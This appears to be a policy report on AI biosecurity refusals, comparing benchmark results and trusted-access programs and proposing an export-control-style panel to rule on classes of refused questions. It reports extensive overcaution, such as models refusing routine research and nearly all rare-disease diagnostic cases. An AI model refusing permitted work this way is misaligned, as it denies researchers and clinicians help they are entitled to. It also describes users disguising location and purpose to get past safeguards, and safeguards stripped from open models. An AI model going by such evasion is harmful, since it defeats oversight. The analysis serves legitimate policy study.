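- 61 "Routine" tasks came from published research. One asks for small proteins that would bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom.
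- 46 "Red-Team" tasks were fictional and hid a hazard in the attached data. One asks for help producing a protein, and only an inspection of the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic.

The team ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each of which paired a model with the software that lets it use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on Routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused legitimate research more often than concealed hazards.

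Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 percent of Routine tasks, and the model declined another 4 percent. Configurations that refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers concluded that the filters reacted mainly to the language of a request rather than the biology behind it.

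The design of the test partly explains this result. Routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", whereas the experts had written the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words. A filter that relies only on wording was therefore almost bound to do badly. The test is still fair for a filter that has to stop deceptive people, since they can choose their words too. But it doesn't show how well the filter stops someone who asks openly for something dangerous.

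The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether someone should accept each task, without doing the task. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13 percent. This hints that a model given the chance to reason can find hazards that a filter misses. The evidence is weak because the filters blocked so many requests that few reached the model.

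#### Questions that a general user should not get answered

Another benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tested whether models answer direct questions. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance, such as ways around the screening of DNA orders | 249 | No general user |
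| Biomedical dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology, which is harmless but sometimes close to a risky subject | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. On the first two sets combined, the least cautious model refused under 10 percent of prompts and the most cautious refused almost all. On the harmless set, nearly every model answered almost all the prompts, and the lowest score was 75 percent. The cautious models made most of their mistakes on questions close to the boundary.

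This looks much better for biologists than BioSecBench-Refusal, but the two benchmarks count different things as mistakes. Marshall and colleagues put detailed questions about techniques for growing and measuring pathogens in the middle set. They think a model should refuse these questions from a general user, even if she is a virologist who does this work every day. Wintermute and colleagues would count a similar refusal as hindering legitimate research, although they accept that some developers may want to be that strict. They disagree about which questions a model should refuse, and neither benchmark can settle that by counting refusals.

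In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer that ran BioTIER on its new model counted any substantive reply as an answer, even if it was incomplete or wrong. A high score on the harmless set therefore doesn't mean the replies would help a researcher.

A refusal rate by itself can also mislead, as *RefusalBench* (2026) argues. That benchmark uses Youden's J, which for refusals is the share of hazardous prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A perfect system scores 1, and one that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. A system with the two highest rates in BioSecBench-Refusal would score 0.62 − 0.74, or −0.12, if we treated all the Routine tasks as harmless. That is somewhat unfair, because Wintermute and colleagues did not claim that the tasks were perfectly safe.

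Safeguards also change without any visible change to the model. Over three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rise by almost 30 percent after Google introduced new blocks, while it still answered harmless prompts as often as before. This suggests that a developer can tighten its safeguards without blocking more harmless questions. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict in the same period. Because of such changes, a researcher's experience with a model in spring may be a poor guide to what it will answer in autumn.

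### The evidence for strong safeguards

Anthropic mainly argues that its newest models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company judges that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. It also cites US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programs. People in such programs would know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

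Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on The New York Times, reports that Anthropic says it cut off several users in 2026. One used an automatically generated account and computers in the United States to reach Claude from an unsupported region. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Users also disguised the purpose of their work to avoid the safeguards.

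One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study, among other things, how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can be legitimate, and Anthropic could not establish whether the users meant harm. It closed the accounts because of the combination of sensitive research and concealment.

These cases are stronger evidence that people with advanced biological projects try to get around the safeguards than that the safeguards prevented a weapon. A scientist in an unsupported country, for example, might hide her location simply because she wants to use the product. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) notes that Anthropic's claims met some skepticism. Outsiders would need the underlying records to judge, but Anthropic has good reasons not to publish them.

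Evidence on how much AI helps is mixed. RefusalBench cites a 2023 exercise in which chatbots suggested potential pandemic pathogens to students without expertise in under an hour. Marshall and colleagues describe a later randomized trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work, some with an AI model. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, though there were signs that AI helped with individual steps. So many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It is also poor evidence about Fable 5 because it used models from mid-2025. It tested novices, whereas Anthropic has recently been concerned about well-trained scientists too.

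Even good safeguards on one model do not stop people from using another model that lacks them. SecureBio found that every openly downloadable model refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts. It estimated that these models were about four months behind closed ones in capability, so a determined person could wait for them to catch up. That delay may still be useful, especially if DNA suppliers and laboratories improve their own checks in the meantime, but the availability of open models weakens the case for refusing questions that an older one already answers well.

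### What a refused researcher can do

She can start by complaining. Anthropic invited feedback on the August changes and gives an email address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, which may not include refusals. Complaints seem to have some effect collectively, since Anthropic presented Fable 5.1's improved safeguards as a response to customers. But it has not promised an individual user a reply or a decision on her question. If a company has suspended her account, a successful appeal would restore the account without changing the classifier.

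The more substantial route is trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users a less restricted service. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such a program for biology.

| | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations, through a person with authority to apply for them | Life sciences researchers, though the first members were US organizations |
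| Evidence | Identity, affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and any further documents OpenAI requests | Criteria specific to the program |
| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic, which developed the program with the US government |
| Deadline, reasons and appeal | The application form and terms provide for none | Anthropic committed itself to none when it announced the program |

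#### OpenAI

The conditions in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* are written for institutions. The applicant warrants that everything in the form is correct. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A university with a compliance office could probably meet these conditions, but a small laboratory would struggle.

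OpenAI also describes a Life Science Research Special Access Program for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Institutions apply through their account representative. Members receive more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponization. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

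People without institutional accounts describe that friction on the forum. A virologist in Taiwan was blocked after asking whether cells infected with an enterovirus change in acidity while the virus replicates. The virologist blamed the words "virus" and "replication", which is plausible but a guess, because the notice didn't include a reason. The virologist also wrote that the university had no institutional account and no budget for one, and that OpenAI's automated help kept repeating the advice to set up a workspace and apply. An immunology student in the United States, who had already given OpenAI identification, proposed yearly checks of individuals based on transcripts, grants and publications.

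These are individual, unverified accounts in a thread that naturally attracted dissatisfied users. They can't show how many scientists are in the same position. But the central complaint fits OpenAI's conditions, since both programs are for organizations.

#### Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic offered a discounted plan to scientists who lead a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once the company verified a leader, she could add the rest of her laboratory. But verification affected only the price, and biologists on the plan still had to use Opus models for their research.

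Researchers who want fuller access need the Life Sciences Verification Program. Its members can use Claude Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic had enrolled only a first group by September. By November, life sciences researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Members give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It has also developed an option that leaves the data with the customer, so a biologist should check which arrangement applies before she describes an unpublished construct. A statute protects the file of an applicant to Commerce, whereas an AI user relies mainly on her contract.

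The US government has also influenced access to Mythos more directly. According to Anthropic's list of announcements, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period. Anthropic then announced that "export controls have been lifted" and that some US organizations had regained access with the government's approval. A scientist could therefore pass the company's checks and still lose access to the model for reasons unrelated to her or her question.

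#### Google

It is less clear what a biologist can do about a refusal from Google. SecureBio's results show that Google's filters block biology prompts, but they don't cover recourse. Google may make some adjustments to the filters by contract for large customers, but an individual scientist would still be no better off than the virologist in Taiwan.

### A decision about the user

Trusted access programs mostly decide whether an organization is trustworthy. This is reasonable because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons program may ask the same virology question in the same words. Anthropic likewise judged conduct when it closed the accounts of users who had hidden their location and purpose, and it did not have to decide whether a grant proposal on chikungunya was itself too dangerous to help with.

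By contrast, officials classifying an export judge only the item and consider the people involved at the licensing stage. AI developers have built something like the licensing stage but offer users no equivalent of the classification request.

Developers decide which subjects count as hazardous when they write a classifier's rules. In August, Anthropic stopped blocking much of elementary biology, which benefited all users. The change resembles an amendment to the Commerce Control List more than an answer to a particular exporter. No user could require Anthropic to consider her question, and the company did not explain individual refusals.

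If the university in Taiwan bought an institutional account and OpenAI approved it, the virologist could probably get an answer about the acidity of infected cells. But nobody would have decided whether the question should have been blocked, and a colleague at another university could still see the same notice.

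## What a ruling procedure for AI refusals would need

Someone would have to examine the question about infected cells and tell the virologist in Taiwan, in writing, whether the filter was right to block it. The export procedures were built for goods and technical data, but they show how such a service might work and where it could go wrong.

### What others have proposed

Researchers have suggested several ways to make biological refusals less arbitrary. None of the published proposals appears to use export-control rulings as a model.

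The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged the federal AI Safety Institute to clarify which chemical and biological models would need safeguards (*Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI*, 2024). The following April, the center noted that developers still had no government guidance on which risks were most important to evaluate and avoid (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Such guidance would work like a control list. It would help a company write its rules, but a user would still have to guess how those rules applied to her question.

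Other proposals call for checking the user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users, because the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose sorting specialized tools trained on biological data into tiers, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Developers could relax the checks for people who use a tool on the developer's servers instead of downloading it, since developers can watch for misuse there.

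*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data that developers use to train biological models. It sorts pathogen data into five levels and places no restrictions on the lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data.

The closest thing to outside review of AI refusals is a test of how language models handle political criticism, run by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that refusals come in many forms that may confuse users, and warns that a model's refusals can carry over into every product built on it. The Board studied models' general behavior and did not provide a procedure for individual complaints.

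### Who may ask

The Commerce Department will classify an instrument for a scientist who only bought it, whereas the State Department usually wants the manufacturer's authorization. A procedure for AI refusals should follow Commerce and let users request a ruling without the developer's consent. The developer would have to supply its records of the refusal, but if it could also block the request, the users with the best complaints might never get a ruling.

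Individuals should be able to file without institutional backing. A Codex user had reported essentially the same problem to OpenAI's forum about a year before starting *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A university, hospital or teachers' association could also file for its members and combine similar complaints into one request.

A fee would discourage careless requests, but also teachers. The Internal Revenue Service charges tens of thousands of dollars for many of its tax rulings. It would be better to ask users for some work, as BIS does when it requires applicants to recommend a classification. They would attach the refused prompt, name the model and the date, and explain what answer they think the rules allow.

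### What the ruling covers

A ruling on a single prompt would be almost useless, because the user's next prompt will be worded differently and systems treat near-identical questions differently. When Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 three sets of symptoms from patients with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, it answered two and refused one (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*).

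A ruling on a whole topic would be too broad, because a topic like virology includes both how a virus enters a cell and how to make it spread more easily.

Some decisions should cover a whole project rather than a single request. Tom's Guide points out that a single biology request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project. But the reviewer then has to consider the people, the institution and the purpose, which makes the decision more like ruling on an export license than classifying an item.

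A ruling would probably be most useful if it covered a class of questions, defined by both the subject and what the answer would enable someone to do. Export law already draws distinctions like this. An engineer can show a foreign postdoc how to run a listed flow cytometer, but she may need a license to explain how to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly define their data levels by the abilities a model could learn from the data.

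Classes have unclear boundaries, so each ruling should include examples of what falls inside and outside the class. BIS's opinion on the word "gene" did this for DNA suppliers with seven hypothetical orders.

### Who decides

Outside experts have no formal role in individual export rulings. A panel on AI refusals would need people who do the kind of research in question and people who understand how a weapons program might use it. It should reserve seats for academics, because the 2026 roster of Commerce's materials committee listed nobody from a university.

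The panel also needs an institution to host it. A developer's own staff could decide quickly, but they would be judging their employer's work. Appeals within Commerce and State have the same weakness. Government reviewers may know about threats that nobody else can discuss, but they could be slow, and an official risks a scandal by wrongly opening a class but very little by wrongly keeping it closed.

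An independent body that several developers fund may be the best compromise, and Meta's Oversight Board is a rough precedent. Meta funds the board through a trust and has committed to following its decisions on individual posts. The board hears only a tiny share of the complaints it receives and publishes the reasons for its decisions. Meta has said it will apply a decision to identical posts in a similar context where it can, so some rulings on single posts become rulings on a class.

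Such a body could still ask governments about the most dangerous subjects. One possible source of advice is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. It is meant to use AI to strengthen resilience to biological threats, so ruling on refusals would be a new job for it.

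### The deadline and what silence means

Commerce's record on classifications shows that a deadline without consequences is not enough.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter arrangement. Some medical products combine a drug with a device, such as a syringe sold already filled with medicine, and it may be unclear which part of the agency should regulate them. Under section 563 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can ask the FDA to designate one, and must recommend which. The FDA has 60 days to reply with reasons. If it doesn't, the company's recommendation becomes the agency's decision. The FDA can then change that decision only with the company's written consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

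This makes the agency bear the consequences of delay and gives the company a reason to recommend something sensible. But the agency's silence decides only how the FDA will regulate the product and which of its centers will do so. The company must still meet the usual requirements before it can sell anything. The 30-day rule for encryption exports allows more, since exports can begin, though only for certain items, customers and destinations.

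If a missed deadline unblocked an AI system's answer by default, the user would get the information itself, and nobody can take it back once the user has read it. Suppose reviewers miss the deadline on 10,000 requests in a year, and one of the answers would give real help to someone making a weapon. Keeping all the answers blocked would delay the other 9,999 users, but releasing them might help that one user cause a disaster that no amount of saved time could justify.

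An attacker could also exploit default permission by flooding the panel with plausible requests until it fell behind, then waiting for his own to pass the deadline. Default permission is therefore unacceptable for the most hazardous questions, even if hardly anyone who asks them means harm.

The objection is much weaker for textbook biology, where the user could find the answer in a library. Defaults could vary with the possible harm:

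| Kind of question | If the panel misses its deadline |
|---|---|
| Textbook science and ordinary clinical questions | The developer answers everyone until the panel rules. |
| Methods that scientists use in legitimate work with pathogens | Vetted users get provisional access, which the developer logs and can withdraw. Others stay blocked. |
| Ways to make a pathogen more dangerous, or to get around the screening of DNA orders | The block stays, and a named senior reviewer takes over the request. |

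Someone has to assign each request to a category before the time limit starts to run, and an attacker will try to make their request look like textbook science. This first sorting should take minutes and err on the side of caution. The user could contest it later.

The bottom row still lacks any real penalty for delay. The panel could at least publish how many requests are overdue and how long users have waited since filing. Its reviewers should also have no other duties, because competing work slowed Commerce's classifications.

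### Reasons and publication

The State Department explained its first ruling on Daniel Bernstein's software in one sentence. AI users often get less explanation than that. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 305 questions from a specialist medical exam. Of these refusals, 266 contained no text, and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had blocked.

A good ruling would identify the question's class, the feature of the question that decided the ruling, and any change or credential that would change the result. Developers could provide some of this without a panel. A refusal notice could immediately show whether a filter blocked the prompt or the answer, or whether the model itself declined.

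The IRS is a better model than Commerce for publishing rulings. When a taxpayer asks how the law applies to a planned transaction, the IRS can answer with a private letter ruling. Since 1976, Congress has required the agency to make these rulings public after removing names, other identifying details, trade secrets and properly classified information. The taxpayer proposes deletions and can go to court if she thinks the agency has removed too little.

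The same approach would protect a biologist's unpublished construct. She could mark the details that would identify it, and the panel could publish the general question and the answer. Redaction works less well in a small field, where colleagues may recognize a project from its outline, so she should also be able to ask the panel to delay publishing the ruling until her paper appears.

From the start, everyone should be able to rely on the panel's rulings on refusals, as they can on the revenue rulings the IRS publishes, because the rulings' main value lies in settling the question for the next user. The panel should not copy the IRS's private letter rulings, which other taxpayers may not cite as precedent, although their advisers read them closely. The select agent program's list of exclusions already gives everyone rulings they can rely on for weakened strains.

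### Appeals in both directions

The FDA sets firmer time limits for appeals than Commerce does. A company has 15 days to request reconsideration of its designation, in no more than five pages, and the agency has 15 days to respond. An AI panel could adopt similar limits and give each appeal to members who took no part in the first decision.

Users will appeal only rulings that keep something restricted, so someone else, perhaps the developer or an outside biosecurity researcher, must be able to challenge rulings that allow too much. GAO's study of Commerce looked only for controls that were too loose. The panel could check for errors in both directions by giving a sample of old requests to a second group that doesn't know the original rulings. If the two groups often disagreed, the classes would need clearer definitions.

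### Which developers are bound

A Commerce Department classification doesn't stop the State Department from claiming jurisdiction over the item. AI users would face a worse version of this problem if each developer ran its own procedure, because one company's ruling would have no effect at the others. A shared panel could issue a single ruling that applied to every developer that joined.

Developers already have a possible common standard in BioTIER, SecureBio's collection of prompts sorted by who should get an answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results from the developer's tests of Beam, a new model, and other models against this outside policy. Beam refused only 64.6 percent of the prompts that general users should not get answered, yet this was the second-best result among 13 models. To share one boundary, many developers would have to refuse more dangerous questions as well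 as fewer harmless ones.

No panel could bind everyone, because some people run models they have downloaded. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organization RAND, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that developers can't enforce safety controls on these models. Her team found that the safeguards on several of them were cheap and easy to remove, and that the models were nearly as capable as the most advanced ones. She adds that getting information is only one small step in a long process, because an attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the agent.

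A ruling that AI models should refuse a class of requests would affect only models that developers run on their own servers. A ruling that models should answer a class may also matter less, since a refused user can often turn to a downloadable model. But hospitals and universities may not let their staff use downloadable models with sensitive data, and the best model for a task may be available only through its developer's servers.

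### A pediatrician's request

Suppose that in July 2026 a pediatrician suspects an infant has an inherited metabolic disease. She enters the symptoms into Fable 5 without the child's name, asks for the ten most likely diagnoses, and gets an empty reply.

This would have been a normal result at the time. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 1,122 rare-disease cases in much this form, and it refused 1,115. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. Severe childhood metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, were among the topics Fable 5 refused most. Rewording seldom helped, and the model still refused 91 percent of the cases it had refused before when the researchers removed the sentence presenting it as an assistant to a physician. They could not determine from outside whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals. The study came out before the company retrained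 that classifier in August.

The pediatrician files a request. If the panel rules only on her prompt, she can ask about this infant again but not about the next one, whose symptoms will differ. The cost would also be absurd. Assume the following, as an illustration rather than an estimate of any company's traffic:

- users ask a model one million biology and medical questions a day;
- the system wrongly refuses 1 percent of them, or 10,000 a day;
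- one in 100 of those refusals leads to a request, which makes 100 requests a day and 36,500 a year;
- a reviewer needs two hours to examine a prompt and write a ruling, and works 1,500 hours a year on requests.

For rulings on classes, we can assume that a reviewer first sorts each request in five minutes, that a year's requests raise 200 new classes, and that each class takes 40 hours because several experts must agree on its limits.

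| | A ruling for each prompt | A ruling for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings a year | 36,500 | 200 |
| Hours spent sorting | None | About 3,040 |
| Hours spent on rulings | 73,000 | 8,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | About 49 | About 7 |
| Who benefits | The user who asked | Everyone with a question in the class |

Ruling on individual prompts would mean handling about ten times as many requests as the 3,700 classifications Commerce completed in fiscal 2023, and 99 percent of the wrongly refused questions would still go unreviewed. The advantage of ruling on classes instead doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions. With 200 classes, ruling on individual prompts would take less time only if each class took more than about 350 hours.

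The panel might rule that every user may ask about the symptoms, diagnosis and treatment of inherited metabolic disease. The ruling's examples would show that this class of questions does not include a request for a poison that causes the same symptoms in a healthy child.

The developer then has to make the system comply, and the panel needs a way to check. Clinicians could write 300 new questions in the class, and the developer would run them without having trained on them. If the true refusal rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no refusals would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Seeing no refusals would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, provided the questions resemble what clinicians ask in practice.

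### Would vetting or retraining be simpler?

Vetting might have helped the pediatrician. OpenAI lists clinical work and "institutionally supervised scientific education" among the approved uses of its trusted access program, so a hospital or university could apply. But vetting suits questions that are safe to answer for only some people. Textbook questions are safe to answer for anyone, so it makes little sense to check the identity of every teacher who asks about natural selection in giraffes.

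Retraining the classifier is a stronger alternative to a ruling procedure. Anthropic's August update unblocked much of elementary biology with no panel and no requests to file. Any ruling would also require some change to the system, so a panel would only add a step before the retraining. A form for reporting bad refusals and a public set of test questions would probably have helped with the pediatrician's question nearly as much as a ruling, and sooner.

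Rulings have more to offer near the boundary. SecureBio suggested that defining the boundary better could reduce the mistakes cautious models make there, and Marshall and colleagues also call for more work on it. A developer can move the boundary by retraining its classifier, but people outside the company can't see where it has moved or argue that it should be somewhere else. A published ruling would let them do both and give the developer new examples for its next round of training.

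### Where the comparison with export control is weakest

A developer is a private company and may decline lawful requests. The government can't simply order it to follow a panel's rulings. An American law that forced a company to answer questions would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and a binding government order not to answer could raise the same prior-restraint problem as the encryption cases.

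The panel would therefore depend mostly on developers' consent, which they would have some reason to give. If independent experts have cleared a class of questions, a company that answers them can show that it acted carefully. That should matter to a company that refuses mainly because it fears blame. Universities and health services could also make participation a condition of buying a developer's product. But a developer could withdraw when a ruling became inconvenient, or rewrite its terms. OpenAI can already change the terms of its trusted access program by posting an update with reasonable notice.

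#### Published information

Export law does not restrict published information, but a safeguard may block it because a model can collect methods from scattered papers, explain the difficult parts and help a user find out why an experiment failed. The Dutch court reasoned similarly about Ron Fouchier's use of known methods.

The panel should treat publication as strong but not conclusive evidence for opening a class. It could ask how much the model's help would add for someone who already had the published sources. Help with diagnosing phenylketonuria would add nothing of use to an attacker. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a system that refuses their routine tasks, which come from published research, is stricter than peer-reviewed journals. Developers may have grounds for being stricter, but they should have to explain them.

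#### Speed

A researcher usually needs an answer within minutes, and no panel of experts could work that fast. Rulings on classes of questions would partly solve this, because the developer could automatically apply an existing ruling to a new question in the same class. The first person to ask about a new subject would still have to wait, or use provisional access if she qualified.

Delays can be harmful in an epidemic. In *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a scientist describes running into AI safeguards while trying to design a vaccine against Lassa fever, after the Nigerian government called for research on one. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. A panel could adopt a narrower rule that moves requests about the outbreak to the front of the queue, without opening every question about the virus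 to everyone.

#### Revealing the boundary

Attackers could use a large collection of rulings to learn which requests narrowly get past the filter. They can already learn some of this by asking the system many questions, but that takes effort and they may lose their accounts.

The panel could publish its rulings on open classes in full and describe closed ones only in general terms, giving vetted researchers the details. Testers of biological safeguards already withhold material. Wintermute and colleagues released two of their 107 tasks and restricted access to the full set. *RefusalBench* publishes a hash of each prompt instead of the text, using a one-way function like the one in Bernstein's Snuffle. Researchers who get the text through approved channels can compute the hash again to check that nobody has altered it. Hashing would protect long technical prompts better than short ones, which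 an attacker could guess and test. Secrecy would also disadvantage users who ask about closed classes, since they would get the vaguest reasons and have the most trouble appealing.

#### Changing models

Models and classifiers change faster than export control lists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports how several models responded in September 2026 when asked how a laboratory technique removes human DNA from clinical samples. The molecular biologist Joshua Quick wrote the question and helped run the test. Claude Opus 5 answered, but its successor, Opus 5.5, refused on biosecurity grounds. Four downloadable models also answered, and Quick rated answers from two of them above Opus 5's. The test had only one question and one judge, but it shows how a researcher can lose access to an answer when a model is upgraded.

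A ruling should therefore apply to the class of questions, not to a model version, and developers should rerun the panel's test questions before each release. If Opus 5.5 had failed on a class the panel had opened, Anthropic would have had to fix the classifier or explain the change.

The developer would sometimes have a good explanation, because a more capable model may give more dangerous help in response to the same question. A class that was safe to open in spring might not be safe in autumn. If a developer showed evidence of a new capability, the panel could let it suspend a ruling on a boundary subject for a few weeks, after which the panel would decide the class again. A ruling on the diagnosis of phenylketonuria could remain in force much longer, because a better model would only make the diagnosis more accurate.
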